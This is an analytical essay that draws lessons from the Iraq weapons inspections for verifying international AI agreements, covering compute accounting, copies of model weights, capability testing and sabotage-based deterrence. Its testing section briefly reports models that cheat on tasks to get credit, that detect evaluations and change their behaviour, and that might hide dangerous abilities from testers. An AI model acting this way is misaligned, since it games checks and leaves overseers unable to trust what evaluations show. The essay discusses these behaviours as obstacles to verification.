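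The Uppsala figures suggest that this model would suit an agreement between only the United States and China, since nearly all the bilateral treaties in the database used it. Reciprocal visits to large training centres would also be more politically acceptable than inspections by a body that each side suspected the other of controlling.

INF inspectors could visit only sites listed under the treaty, and governments relied on their own intelligence to look for missiles elsewhere. After inspections ended in 2001, they had only intelligence. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile. Russia denied it, and neither side had the right to carry out inspections that could have settled the matter. The United States withdrew in 2019, and in 2025 Russia announced that it would no longer respect the limits.

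Withdrawal was the only serious penalty the treaty provided, and withdrawing took five years. A violator could complete twenty consecutive 90-day training runs in that time. Reciprocity could still protect routine access to declared data centres, because a refusal would be obvious within a day and the other side could respond by refusing access to its own. It would help much less against a hidden cluster, because the violator could keep admitting inspectors everywhere else.

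## Undocumented destruction and the problem of proving absence

When inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002, the government told them that it had destroyed the last of its banned weapons in 1991. This was largely true, but Iraq had destroyed them in secret and got rid of most of the records, so it could not prove its claim to the inspectors. A state that signed an AI agreement could face the same problem if it had deleted a model or scrapped chips without outside observers.

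### The secret destruction of 1991

Resolution 687 required Iraq to destroy its weapons under international supervision. According to UNSCOM's January 1999 report, Iraq instead decided in April 1991 to hide about two thirds of its operational force of banned missiles. It also hid chemical and biological weapons. That summer, after inspections had begun, Hussein Kamel ordered staff to destroy the hidden stocks. UNMOVIC's working paper *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003) records Iraq's explanation that the weapons would otherwise "complicate matters and prolong the process with UNSCOM".

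Iraq admitted the destruction in March 1992. It then had to show how much it had destroyed, but it had little evidence. It gave UNSCOM handwritten notes of spoken orders to remove any evidence of the nerve agent VX, as proof that no other VX records existed. UNSCOM was reluctant to accept this because inspectors had often found documents that Iraq had described as lost.

Some methods of destruction left inspectors nothing to count. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed 29,662 chemical and biological munitions, most of them empty. According to UNSCOM figures reproduced by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, inspectors accepted the destruction of about 13,660, or 46 per cent. Iraq said it had melted another 15,900, but no one can work out the number of shells from the melted metal.

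Iraq also lied about some destruction that had taken place. It claimed to have destroyed its hidden missile launchers in July 1991, until UNSCOM disproved this in 1997. Iraq then said it had destroyed five of them in October 1991. When UNSCOM asked why the army had wanted to keep them, Tariq Aziz ordered the Iraqi experts not to discuss it.

### A missile account that almost balanced

UNSCOM came closest to a complete account for the 819 long-range missiles Iraq had imported. The supplier gave UNSCOM delivery figures and engine serial numbers, so Iraq could not alter the starting total.

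| What happened to the missiles | Number | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Used before 1980, for example in training | 8 | Iraqi documents |
| Fired in the war with Iran | 516 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by other sources |
| Used in tests | 69 | Iraqi documents, partly confirmed by other sources |
| Fired in the 1991 Gulf War | 93 | Iraqi documents, nearly all confirmed by other sources |
| Destroyed in front of inspectors | 48 | UNSCOM's own observation |
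| Destroyed in secret | 85 | Iraqi documents, and the remains of 83 engines |
| Total | 819 | |

UNSCOM's commissioners said they were satisfied about 817 of the 819 missiles. Their confidence depended heavily on Iraqi paperwork for the 686 missiles that Iraq said it had used before or during the Gulf War. But the inspectors could check the secret destruction by digging up the remains and using the engine numbers.

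Inspectors had less success with anything Iraq had made itself. An Iraqi inventory listed seven missiles made in Iraq among those destroyed, but inspectors never found any trace of them. They also could not confirm what had happened to more than 500 tonnes of fuel that only the banned missiles used. If Iraq still had the fuel, it might also have kept missiles that could use it.

### A VX account that could not balance

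Inspectors had no supplier's total for VX because Iraq had made it at its main chemical weapons plant. The sum they needed was

*VX remaining = VX made − VX used − VX destroyed.*

Iraq declared that it had made 3.9 tonnes of VX. About 2.4 tonnes came from five production trials between late 1987 and May 1988. Iraq said it destroyed this material later in 1988 because it had spoiled. Surviving documents roughly confirmed the amount produced. Inspectors found breakdown products of VX in samples from where Iraq said it had dumped the agent, but they could not work out how much had been there.

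Iraq made the other 1.5 tonnes in 1990 and said it had destroyed them in the summer of 1991. It had almost no records of that year's work. To show that no VX had remained from its earlier programme, it presented lists of the plant's stocks from December 1990 and January 1991, none of which mentioned VX. But if Iraq had destroyed 1.5 tonnes the following summer, the material should have been on those lists. UNMOVIC pointed out that the lists also left out some places where Iraq could have stored chemical weapons. Either the lists were incomplete and could not show that the VX was gone, or Iraq's account of the 1.5 tonnes was wrong.

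Experts whom UNSCOM consulted in February 1998 thought Iraq might have been able to make 50 to 100 tonnes of VX before 1991, although of uncertain quality. That is 13 to 26 times what Iraq declared. This was an estimate of capacity, and nobody had evidence that Iraq had made that much, but inspectors could not rule it out without production records.

Laboratory tests did not settle the matter either. In 1998, the first tests on missile warhead remains showed traces of VX breakdown products, although Iraq had always denied putting VX into weapons. In a second set of tests, one laboratory found a chemical that could have come from a nerve agent or, according to some experts, from a detergent, while two others found no such chemical. Inspectors also found that UNSCOM had destroyed more of one raw material than Iraq had declared. A country carefully hiding a stock is unlikely to have planned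 that mistake, so at least some of the discrepancies probably came from bad bookkeeping.

In early March 2003, Iraq made a late attempt to account for the VX and anthrax it had destroyed. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003) reported that Iraq would soon give inspectors a method for measuring the amounts. UNMOVIC doubted that the method would be accurate enough for VX. It also said that confirming the dumping of 1.5 tonnes would not answer its main question, whether Iraq had learned to make VX that could be stored without degrading. Inspectors can use a dump site to show that a country destroyed at least some amount, but not to determine how much it made.

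UNSCOM did not attempt an overall balance for biological weapons because it had no reliable figures for how much Iraq had made or destroyed.

### Who has to prove what

In August 1998 Iraq insisted that UNSCOM either prove that Iraq still had banned items or declare it disarmed. UNSCOM refused, because Iraq controlled the most important information, and reversing the burden of proof would have rewarded Iraq for hiding it. But a government that has destroyed both its weapons and its records cannot prove it has disarmed, however honest it becomes.

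To make the task more manageable, UNMOVIC grouped about 100 unresolved issues into 29 clusters and suggested how Iraq could help resolve each one. The Security Council had asked for clearly defined tasks, partly so that nobody could keep demanding more evidence after Iraq had supplied what the inspectors first requested. UNMOVIC admitted that it could usually define a problem precisely but often could not list every way of solving it.

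On 7 March 2003 Hans Blix told the Security Council that UNMOVIC needed either credible accounts or "the proscribed items, if they exist". In his speech, which the Acronym Institute published, he suggested that interviews could replace some of the missing documents. Iraq had just named many people who had taken part in the destruction, but its earlier lists had been poor. It had named fewer than 132 specialists in the whole chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's files listed more than 325 people who had done research or held responsible positions at the main plant alone.

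Missing records were weak evidence of hidden weapons, because Iraq would have lacked those records whether it had destroyed everything or kept a tenth. Suppose gaps like those in the VX accounts would appear 95 per cent of the time if Iraq had kept some VX, and 90 per cent of the time if it had secretly destroyed it all. An analyst who had thought both cases equally likely should raise the chance of hidden VX only from 50 to 51 per cent.

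### South Africa also destroyed records

South Africa dismantled its nuclear weapons before inspectors arrived, as Iraq did with much of its arsenal, but most governments believed South Africa's account. It built seven nuclear devices and secretly took them apart by 1991. President F. W. de Klerk announced this in March 1993, and South Africa invited the IAEA to visit every site connected with the programme.

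South Africa had destroyed most of its records on the weapons, according to Kelley, though it is sometimes described as having opened its records. It still had the daily operating logs of its enrichment plant, and *Designing Denuclearization Regimes* (Forden, 2018) describes how inspectors used them. The inspectors had first tried to account for all the uranium in the country, but more had stuck inside the unusual enrichment machinery than they expected. They then used the logs and surviving fragments of the bombs' non-nuclear parts to conclude that the amount of highly enriched uranium produced was consistent with the declared weapons programme. They did not complete the full uranium balance for 18 years.

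The IAEA accepted South Africa's account without waiting 18 years, because it met a standard that Forden calls a "technically coherent picture". The production figures, equipment, documents and testimony had to fit together, with no significant evidence contradicting them. The IAEA used the same standard for Iraq's nuclear programme. A government that can invent a false total would struggle to invent hundreds of engineering details that all agree.

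Politics also helped. South Africa wanted to show that it had disarmed, and other governments had come to trust it enough to let it keep its highly enriched uranium under IAEA inspection. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years and would probably not have got the same benefit of the doubt if it had produced the same logs. Kelley's first lesson from his work in both countries and in Libya is still that governments should not destroy evidence until inspectors have had the chance to analyse it thoroughly.

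### What a fruitless search proves

By March 2003, inspectors had found no sign of banned chemical or biological work since 1998. How far that should have changed anyone's mind depends on how likely they were to find weapons if there were any. If *p* is the belief before the search that weapons exist, and *d* is the chance that the search would find them if they did, then after an unsuccessful search

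*new belief = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].*

Suppose an official is 90 per cent sure that Iraq has weapons, and inspectors have a 50 per cent chance of finding any that exist. Out of 100 such cases, weapons would exist in 90, and the inspectors would miss them in 45. They would also find nothing in the 10 cases without weapons. Weapons would therefore exist in 45 of the 55 cases where the inspectors found nothing, so the official should still be about 82 per cent sure after a fruitless search. If the inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding the weapons, they would miss them in only 9 cases, and the official's belief should drop to 9 out of 19, or about 47 per cent.

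The table gives the new belief for several starting points.

| Belief before the search | Search has a 20% chance of success | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 44% | 33% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% | 88% | 82% | 47% | 8% |
| 99% | 99% | 98% | 91% | 50% |

UNMOVIC did not estimate its chance of detection, which would have varied with the target. It thought a full-sized chemical or biological plant would be easy to detect, although Iraq might disguise it as a civilian one, and that small, underground or mobile plants would be harder. Inspectors had followed up reports of underground sites, sometimes with ground-penetrating radar, and found nothing of interest, but UNMOVIC acknowledged they might have missed a hidden entrance. The 3.9 tonnes of VX that Iraq had declared would have fitted on one lorry.

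An official who was 90 per cent sure that Iraq had a large factory, and equally sure that it had a hidden lorry-load of VX, should therefore have changed his mind much more about the factory when inspectors found neither. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of finding the factory and a 20 per cent chance of finding the VX, his belief should have dropped to 47 per cent for the factory and only to 88 per cent for the VX.

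Further searches would have helped, but only up to a point. If every round of inspections had an independent 50 per cent chance of finding any weapons that existed, eight fruitless rounds would reduce the probability that Iraq had weapons from 90 per cent to about 3 per cent. But the rounds would not be independent, because a team that misses a hidden door in January may well miss it again in June. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that any weapons are somewhere these inspections would never find them. Then no number of visits could reduce the probability below about 82 per cent. Inspectors would do better to change their methods, for example by tracing purchases or interviewing new witnesses, than to repeat the same visits.

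UNMOVIC had less than four months for this work, and was still building up its staff during the first, according to its *Twelfth quarterly report of the Executive Chairman* (2003). The Iraq Survey Group searched for well over a year, and could jail and question Iraqi scientists. If it had a 99 per cent chance of finding a stockpile that existed, its failure to find one would have reduced an 82 per cent belief in a stockpile to about 4 per cent. Its conclusion that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991 is therefore much stronger evidence than UNMOVIC's findings, even though nobody ever completed the accounting for VX.

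### Did the inspections work?

A 2021 article in The Conversation argues that the Iraq inspections showed that disarmament can be verified "to a high degree of confidence", and that the Iraq Survey Group's findings support this. Kelley, who took part in the inspections, similarly writes that by 2003 the IAEA had thoroughly documented the absence of a nuclear programme.

Some verification specialists object to the popular account that inspectors had deterred Saddam from seeking banned weapons and correctly established before the war that Iraq had none. They think it exaggerates both what inspectors can do and how much confidence their findings should give other governments.

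The sceptics are right that inspectors had not established that Iraq had no chemical or biological weapons. UNMOVIC had found none, but it never said that there were none. Less than two weeks before the invasion, it wrote that it could not rule out that Iraq had kept some ability to make VX, and that it did not dismiss reports of underground plants. The IAEA was more confident because a nuclear programme needs large plants and rare materials. Even so, the Arms Control Association recorded that in 1999 the agency could not rule out with absolute certainty that Iraq had hidden something.

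The sceptics' case is weaker on disarmament. A UN-appointed panel of experts concluded in 1999 that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes has been eliminated". The Iraq Survey Group, which had no reason to favour the UN, credited aggressive inspections with forcing Saddam to admit to the nuclear programme and give up or destroy parts of it. Inspections also contributed to the secret destruction because they were more intrusive than Saddam had expected, though UNSCOM could not measure this effect at the time.

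Iraq did not rebuild its chemical or biological weapons between 1998 and 2002, when no inspectors were in the country, so their presence cannot have been the only thing restraining it. But UNMOVIC found that missile work had surged in the same period and included a missile that had flown 183 kilometres in a test, above the limit of 150. After UNMOVIC ruled the missile illegal, Iraq began destroying its stock on 1 March 2003. Inspectors clearly made a difference where they had a numerical limit and a missile they could test against it.

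### Hidden chips and copied models

Harack and colleagues call this difficulty the "asymmetric burden of proof". A state can prove that it has an AI capability by demonstrating it, and it can show what a particular research team is doing, but it will struggle to show that no other team exists.

*Lessons from the Iraq Weapons Inspections for Verifying International AI Agreements* suggests that verifiers use the fact that computing power is finite, besides checking a state's declaration and looking for omissions. The more of a state's chips they can account for, the smaller any secret project can be.

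This method would give verifiers of a compute limit something UNSCOM lacked for VX, as long as they knew how many chips the state had in the first place. Suppose verifiers estimate that a state has 3 million AI chips, give or take 5 per cent, and have accounted for 2.9 million. The state could be hiding anywhere from none to 250,000. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 250,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second could complete a run of about 8 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations in 90 days, eight times a limit of 10<sup>26</sup>. Further inspections of declared data centres would not narrow the range of chips that could be hidden, because the uncertainty comes from the estimate of the total.

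Chips bought abroad are like Iraq's imported missiles, since the supplier can provide numbers that the buyer cannot change, while chips that a state makes itself are more like the VX that Iraq made itself. Harack and colleagues acknowledge that secret production would make accounts of known chips misleading. They suggest that verifiers could still estimate how much secret production was possible, because engineers and money committed to known factories are not available for hidden ones. That estimate would be rough, like the experts' estimate of 50 to 100 tonnes of VX.

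Proving that nobody has kept a copy of a model's weights is much harder. Harack and colleagues say it is extremely difficult to show credibly that data has not been copied. Inspectors can watch a developer erase a file, but copying a file uses up no scarce material, so they have no known total to compare with the amount destroyed.

Even an honest government might not know whether a copy of a model survived. Suppose a developer had kept the model on 40 machines over two years, and each machine had a 2 per cent chance of having made an unrecorded backup. There would be a 55 per cent chance that at least one such backup existed. If inspectors found it later, it would probably be seen as evidence of cheating, just as the launchers that Iraq kept for three extra months were.

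Verifiers could limit the doubt about whether a copy of a model survives if someone had kept the necessary records from the start, since these can't be reconstructed years later. If a model takes up a terabyte, and complete logs show that only 50 gigabytes left the building while the model was there, nobody can have sent a full copy out over the network. Somebody could still have carried one out on a disk, so verifiers would also need to know who had access to the weights and where all the storage devices went.

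### Proving that a model lacks a dangerous ability

Some agreements might allow a developer to release a model only if it cannot do something dangerous, such as help an untrained person make a weapon. Testers can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to do the task once, but failed attempts do not prove that it lacks the ability. The testers may have prompted it badly, given it poor tools or stopped too early. Later users may find a better way to get the model to do the task, so a finding that it is harmless can become out of date even if nobody changes the model.

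Testers can disagree widely about a model even when they can test it directly. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that the model completes half the time. For a model that sometimes cheats, getting credit without properly doing the task, the estimate might be 10 hours if testers count those attempts as failures and 200 hours if they count them as successes.

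If an agreement required special controls on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, one scoring rule would put this model well under the limit and the other would put it far over. Counting cheating as failure probably understates the model's ability, because it might have completed some of those tasks honestly, while counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. The parties would have to choose a rule before anyone tested a model, since afterwards each party would know which rule favoured it.

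A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites research showing that recent models detect evaluations and adjust their behaviour, and argues that full access to a model's weights and training logs does not solve this. The paper's wider conclusions about AI oversight, which it presents as hypotheses, are based on one person's ratings of six cases.

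The arithmetic of a fruitless search also applies to testing AI models. Suppose testers think there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and their tests would reveal it 90 per cent of the time. If the tests don't find it, that chance drops to 9 per cent. But if the model would hide the ability in half of the cases where the tests should have revealed it, the tests would reveal it only 45 per cent of the time, and finding nothing would lower the chance only to 35 per cent. A developer could cooperate fully and still be unable to give its rivals a better answer, because it would not know whether the model had the ability either.

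For these reasons, an agreement would be easier to verify if it limited things that leave physical evidence, such as computing power, and used ability tests as an additional safeguard. A model trained below a compute limit may still be dangerous, but inspectors could at least agree on whether a state had broken the limit.

### What to record from the first day

This list of records for an AI agreement is an inference from the Iraqi accounts, as no named author has drawn such a list from them. Each record would have helped with a problem that UNSCOM or UNMOVIC could not solve.

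| Problem in Iraq | Record for an AI agreement |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside Iraq knew how much VX it had made | Factory output and sales of AI chips, with serial numbers, from before the agreement as well as after |
| Iraq melted 15,900 munitions | Serial numbers of scrapped chips, checked by inspectors before anyone shreds them |
| Sampling showed that Iraq had dumped VX, but not how much | A log of every copy of a restricted model, and of all large transfers out of the buildings that held it |
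| Iraq's stock lists left out material it said it had | Regular, dated inventories, with fingerprints that the other parties hold |
| Iraq named fewer than 132 chemical weapons specialists | Names and roles of staff with access to restricted models, held under seal until a dispute |

Record-keeping should start before the agreement takes effect. If negotiations last two years, a state has two years to move chips, copy models and discard logs before the first inspection. Governments could promise at the start of talks to preserve everything relevant, as companies in a lawsuit have to do. They would not need to show the records to anyone until they had signed.

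An agreement should also let states correct a false declaration. Iraq hid weapons in April 1991 and by July wanted to get rid of them, but handing them over would have meant admitting that it had lied, so it destroyed them secretly. If a state could amend its declaration without penalty during the first six months, an official who discovered an undeclared cluster would have a reason to report it rather than quietly take it apart. The period would have to end on a fixed date, because otherwise a state could wait to correct its declaration until it was about to be caught.

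An agreement could treat failure to keep a record as a breach in itself, with a modest penalty such as extra inspections. Inspectors would then not have to choose between ignoring a gap in the records and treating it as proof of a hidden project. Two great powers would also find this easier to accept than a rule that presumed them guilty.

The models themselves would be the hardest evidence to preserve. If a developer deletes a dangerous model, inspectors cannot later test whether it broke the rules, but if the developer keeps it, somebody may steal or use it. One possible compromise is to store a single encrypted copy and divide the key among the parties so that none could open it alone. The parties would still have to trust the developer's claim that no other copy existed.

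## Saddam Hussein's ambiguity and the 2003 war

By early 2003 Saddam Hussein had no banned weapons except some missiles that exceeded the permitted range, but his government's behavior persuaded much of the world that it was hiding something. Many commentators say he wanted Iran to think he might still have chemical or biological weapons. A competing account, based on captured Iraqi records, is that his officials mostly tried to show that the weapons were gone, but were not believed because of their earlier lies and disorganization. Under an AI agreement, a country could likewise hint at banned capabilities it doesn't have, or try to prove its compliance and fail.

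### Iran and the Security Council

The UN Security Council would lift sanctions only if it believed that Iraq had disarmed, but the same belief might lead Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s, to attack. The CIA's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004), the chapter of the Iraq Survey Group's report about Saddam's motives, names Iran as his main reason for wanting weapons of mass destruction. He thought that chemical weapons had stopped Iran's ground offensives and that missile attacks on Tehran had broken its will to fight. He also believed that his weapons had kept the American-led coalition from marching on Baghdad in 1991.

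The Survey Group concluded that Saddam therefore kept publicly pretending that Iraq still had the capability and never resolved the contradiction. It reported that he believed the UN's failure to reach a firm conclusion made Iran hesitate.

Saddam said something similar after his capture. The National Security Archive (2009) obtained the FBI's records of 20 formal interviews and at least five casual conversations with him between February and June 2004. According to Reuters' *FBI says Saddam's weapons bluff aimed at Iran*, George Piro, the agent who questioned him, noted in June 2004 that Saddam thought Iraq must not look weak to its enemies, above all Iran. The Spokesman-Review reported that Saddam had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about how the United States would react if he kept inspectors out.

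This is weaker evidence of a bluff than the headlines suggested. Saddam was explaining why he had refused to let inspectors return between 1998 and 2002, and a ruler can want to hide his weakness without pretending to have weapons. *The Iraq Survey Group Leads Its Witness Saddam Hussein* (2009), a post on the blog emptywheel, also argued that his questioners had steered him towards the answer. Saddam was a prisoner awaiting trial, and the story about Iran made him look like a shrewd defender of his country.

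The Survey Group's own evidence is mixed. Saddam's cousin Ali Hasan al-Majid said that Saddam had never discussed deception as a policy, though he liked to say that war was mostly deception. Saddam had reason to fear Iran, which had fired more than 60 missiles at an opposition group's base in April 2001. But Iraqi leaders between 1998 and 2003 saw Iran as a long-term danger rather than an immediate one, and Iraq publicly denied having the weapons.

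The best evidence for deliberate ambiguity is what Saddam told his own generals. Until late 2002 he told them to leave certain matters to him because he had "something in his hand". When he told them that December that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, they were surprised and morale dropped. If the generals had believed in a secret arsenal, Iranian spies may have heard about it from them. But Saddam may equally have been trying to keep up his army's confidence.

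### The cheater's dilemma

*Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) offers a different explanation. If Iraq's leaders admitted more about their old programmes, the Security Council became less likely to lift sanctions, but if they kept denying them, sanctions also stayed in place. The leaders also struggled to control their subordinates. In a talk on this research, Braut-Hegghammer described arguments within the government in the months before the war about what to disclose and what to deny.

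The blog post *Harrer on Iraqi WMD* (2020) quotes a book by Gudrun Harrer, an Austrian writer on the nuclear inspections, who gives the example of a filament-winding machine, which can make parts for centrifuges. If Iraq had admitted to owning the machine after the inspectors seemed to have forgotten about it, they would have asked what else Iraq had left out. After years of "cheat and retreat", each new admission looked like a sign that Iraq was hiding more.

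Iraq drew suspicion both by withholding a document and by handing it over. Inspectors found the document at Iraq's air force headquarters in July 1998. It listed the chemical bombs that Iraq had used against Iran in the 1980s, and Iraqi officials took it out of the chief inspector's hands. Iraq had no stockpile to protect, but according to the Survey Group, officials feared that Iran would use such papers to sue for compensation. Iraq kept the document for more than four years, which looked like proof that it was hiding weapons. After UNMOVIC got it, Hans Blix told the Council in January 2003 that it listed about 6,500 fewer bombs than Iraq claimed to have used, so inspectors had to ask where those bombs were.

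The Survey Group, which generally stressed Saddam's long-term ambitions, also found a good deal of evidence that supports Braut-Hegghammer. In the 1990s, military-industry staff had to sign promises to obey the UN's restrictions, and in 1997 scientists handed in whole rooms of documents. The minister who collected them did not know what happened to them. The penalty for keeping documents was death, which probably made compliance worse in one respect, because a scientist who found an old file at home in 1999 could have handed it in only by confessing to a capital offence.

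Officials had other things to hide. Before inspections, the security services removed papers about prisoners, human rights abuses and Saddam's family. Military industry hid its illegal purchases of conventional arms. The army kept moving air-defence equipment to protect it from American missiles, and the committee that dealt with inspectors never thought that this would look suspicious. In February 2003 Colin Powell played recordings to the Security Council in which Iraqi officers discussed how to clear sites before inspectors came. Helfont (2023) argued in *The Iraq War's Intelligence Failures Are Still Misunderstood* that the officers feared inspectors would find traces of old weapons and mistake them for new ones.

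Braut-Hegghammer's account fits the winter of 2002 to 2003 well, because several officials independently described Saddam's orders to cooperate and documents support some of what they said. It fits the previous four years less well. In December 1998 Saddam secretly cancelled Iraq's acceptance of every UN resolution since the Gulf War, and in 1999 he asked how long it would take to make chemical agents. His minister said about six months for mustard gas, but Saddam never followed up.

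The most famous explanation for why Saddam kept inspectors out during those years is that he was bluffing to deter Iran. Fear of Iran may have played a part, but it is probably the explanation we need least. A simpler one is that he expected sanctions to continue either way. He used to ask his ministers whether they preferred sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. *Sanctions with Inspectors*, a book chapter on the case, argues that the main obstacle to full openness was convincing Baghdad that sanctions could ever end.

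Neither account is based on firm records of Saddam's reasoning. He gave important orders orally, and many files on security policy seem to have been burned. The Survey Group warned that detainees who feared prosecution tended to blame people who were dead or had fled.

### Why American officials were so sure

The discovery of Tarmiya in 1991 and Iraq's admissions about biological weapons in 1995 had proved right the analysts who assumed the worst. These discoveries were good reason to suspect Iraq, but they could not show what it had done since. War on the Rocks' *The Icarus Trap* notes that the 1995 admissions only deepened the belief that Iraq had more to hide.

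A CIA assessment of 1 August 2002 stated flatly that Saddam had maintained his chemical weapons effort since inspections ended and had invested more in biological weapons. Analysts also took the lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment, as they did with the mobile laboratories Curveball described.

People still disagree about how much political pressure contributed to the agencies' error. The WMD Commission found no sign that the agencies had distorted the evidence and concluded that they were "simply wrong". But it had no mandate to examine how politicians used their intelligence. Paul Pillar, who oversaw American intelligence analysis on the Middle East at the time, wrote in 2006 that the administration had already decided on war and used intelligence to justify it.

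The public also got a simpler version than officials did. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *White Paper on Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs*, part of its 2004 inquiry, describes how an intelligence officer preparing the unclassified summary left out the section on whether Saddam would use his weapons. He did so partly because analysts had little confidence in those judgments, and partly because he did not want to tell Saddam what they thought he was thinking. In 2008 a majority of the same committee concluded that officials had presented some claims as fact when the intelligence did not support them. Sir John Chilcot, who led the British inquiry, said in 2016 that the British government had presented the threat with a certainty that was not justified.

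The evidence fits a combination of the two failures. Most analysts sincerely believed that Iraq had weapons, and political leaders then exaggerated how certain and how urgent the danger was.

It is less clear that an accurate estimate would have prevented the war. *Why Did the United States Invade Iraq?* (2023) divides historians into those who think the Bush administration mainly feared Iraqi weapons and links to terrorists, and those who think it mainly wanted to preserve American dominance. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, writing for the political science blog Duck of Minerva, take the first view, arguing that the chief motive was to stop a suspected nuclear programme. If they are right, better verification might have prevented the war. If American leaders wanted to remove Saddam anyway, an inspection report that found no weapons would only have made the war harder to justify.

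### From the December declaration to the invasion

Iraq delivered its final declaration on 7 December 2002, as Resolution 1441 required. It ran to about 12,000 pages, and Blix told the Council on 19 December that it contained little new. The same day, Powell called it a further material breach. A truthful declaration from a country with no weapons would also have contained little new about weapons, although it could have explained the old discrepancies better.

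Saddam thought he was doing well. According to the CIA, he gathered senior officials that month, ordered them to cooperate completely and said the UN would report on 27 January that Iraq was doing so. The Republican Guard was to show inspectors its records, and even its battle plans if they asked. "What can they discover, when we have nothing?" he had told his ministers that autumn. His minister of military industry could not see why President Bush would make such threats without proof, and began to wonder whether Saddam had hidden something from him.

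On 16 January inspectors found a batch of empty chemical warheads in a storage depot. Iraq said it had overlooked them. On 27 January Blix gave the Council a much harsher report than Saddam had expected, saying that Iraq did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament. Powell made the American case on 5 February.

Iraq then made more concessions. It allowed U-2 flights and dropped its opposition to private interviews with scientists. On 14 February Saddam banned private companies and individuals from making or importing banned weapons, though his order did not mention the government. In early March Iraq was destroying its illegal missiles, and Blix said that the remaining disarmament work would take months.

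The United States, Britain and Spain had meanwhile asked the Council for a resolution that would open the way to war. France said it would veto any such resolution, and on 17 March the three countries gave up on the vote. Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. The inspectors withdrew on 18 March, after 731 inspections at 411 sites, and the invasion began two days later. More than 200,000 American troops were already in the region, and a force that large could not wait there indefinitely for inspectors to finish.

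The Conversation argues that the uncertainty inspectors left helped the United States make its case for war. Saddam had contributed to that uncertainty for years, and in his last four months he had no quick way to remove it.

### Claims about AI models that outsiders cannot test

Applying this history to AI is an inference. In an agreement between the United States and China, each country's treaty partner would also be its main rival, so neither government could tell one thing to its partner and another to its rival. A country's developers could send the conflicting message instead. A company raising money or recruiting engineers has good reason to say its unreleased model is far ahead of everyone else's, and its government might be assuring Beijing or Washington that same week that nobody in the country is close to an agreed limit.

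Governments might not mind the confusion, because smaller rivals might be more careful with a country they believed had a powerful military AI system in reserve, whether or not the system worked.

Outsiders have few ways to check such claims. They cannot run an unreleased model, and the developer chooses which tests to report and how much computing to spend on each answer. Even claims about hardware are hard to settle. A month after DeepSeek reported training V3 on 2,048 chips, Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, told CNBC he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, which it could not talk about because of export controls. Both statements could be true, because a company can own 50,000 chips and train one model on 2,048 of them.

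Inspectors could test a boast more easily than a denial. An agreement could require any developer that publicly claimed an ability above the agreed limit to show the evidence to inspectors or withdraw the claim. Companies would probably publish less as a result, depriving governments of one of their main sources of information about each other.

A government might also be honest but badly informed, as some of Saddam's ministers were. Officials responsible for a dozen AI companies may not know what each is training. Company staff might wipe logs before an inspection to hide something unrelated to the agreement, such as pirated training data or smuggled chips, and inspectors would not know why the logs were missing. Inspectors could promise not to report unrelated offences, though a government would find it hard to ignore chips smuggled past its own export controls.

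### Deterrence by sabotage

If two governments cannot verify each other's AI work, one may use force to stop the other's. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed basing deterrence on that possibility. They call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If any state made an aggressive bid for sole control of very powerful AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. They might start by covertly interfering with training runs, then move to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort could bomb data centres. Because governments would expect this response, none should make such a bid.

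The paper argues that this already describes the situation between the great powers. It recommends that governments make it more stable by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and being more open about their projects.

The danger is that a government attacks a project that never existed, as the United States did in Iraq. A government that wants to limit its losses would sabotage a suspected project if

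*p × s × L > K.*

Here *p* is the probability that the forbidden project is real, *s* is the chance that the attack would stop it, *L* is the loss the government expects if the project succeeds, and *K* is the loss from attacking, including retaliation. Suppose L is 100. A covert cyberattack with a 50 per cent chance of success and a K of 5 is worthwhile at any suspicion above 10 per cent. A missile strike with a 90 per cent chance of success and a K of 50 is worthwhile only above 56 per cent. A government could therefore take the mildest steps on the weakest evidence. If it attacked projects at the 10 per cent threshold, nine out of ten would be innocent.

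The formula also shows why strong claims about AI are destabilising. The more a government believes that a rival's superintelligence would be a catastrophe, the larger L is and the less evidence the government needs before it acts.

The target might not be able to tell that anyone had attacked it. Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions, nearly eight a day, during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips. Most had ordinary causes such as faulty hardware. A government that knew its rival had a policy of covert sabotage might blame the rival for failures like these and retaliate.

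Jason Ross Arnold, in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), argued that the scheme depends on governments seeing each other's progress, which they cannot do reliably. Chips and data centres are poor measures of that progress because better methods can produce surprising advances with modest hardware. Governments could therefore miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one, and spying more to find out could itself provoke a crisis. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute similarly argued that deterrence needs a clear limit that states would cross well before anyone built superintelligence.

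Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence does not need perfect observation, and that AI companies guard their secrets badly enough for foreign spies to learn a great deal. They also suggested treating fully automated AI research as the line that would justify a response.

A clear line would help, but the reply about spies is less reassuring after Iraq. American intelligence had intercepts, defectors and satellite images, and much of that material was accurate. Analysts still drew the wrong conclusion because they misunderstood why Iraqis were acting as they did. Spies in an AI company might likewise report correctly that its staff were deleting logs or hiding a cluster, but miss that the reason was a smuggling case.

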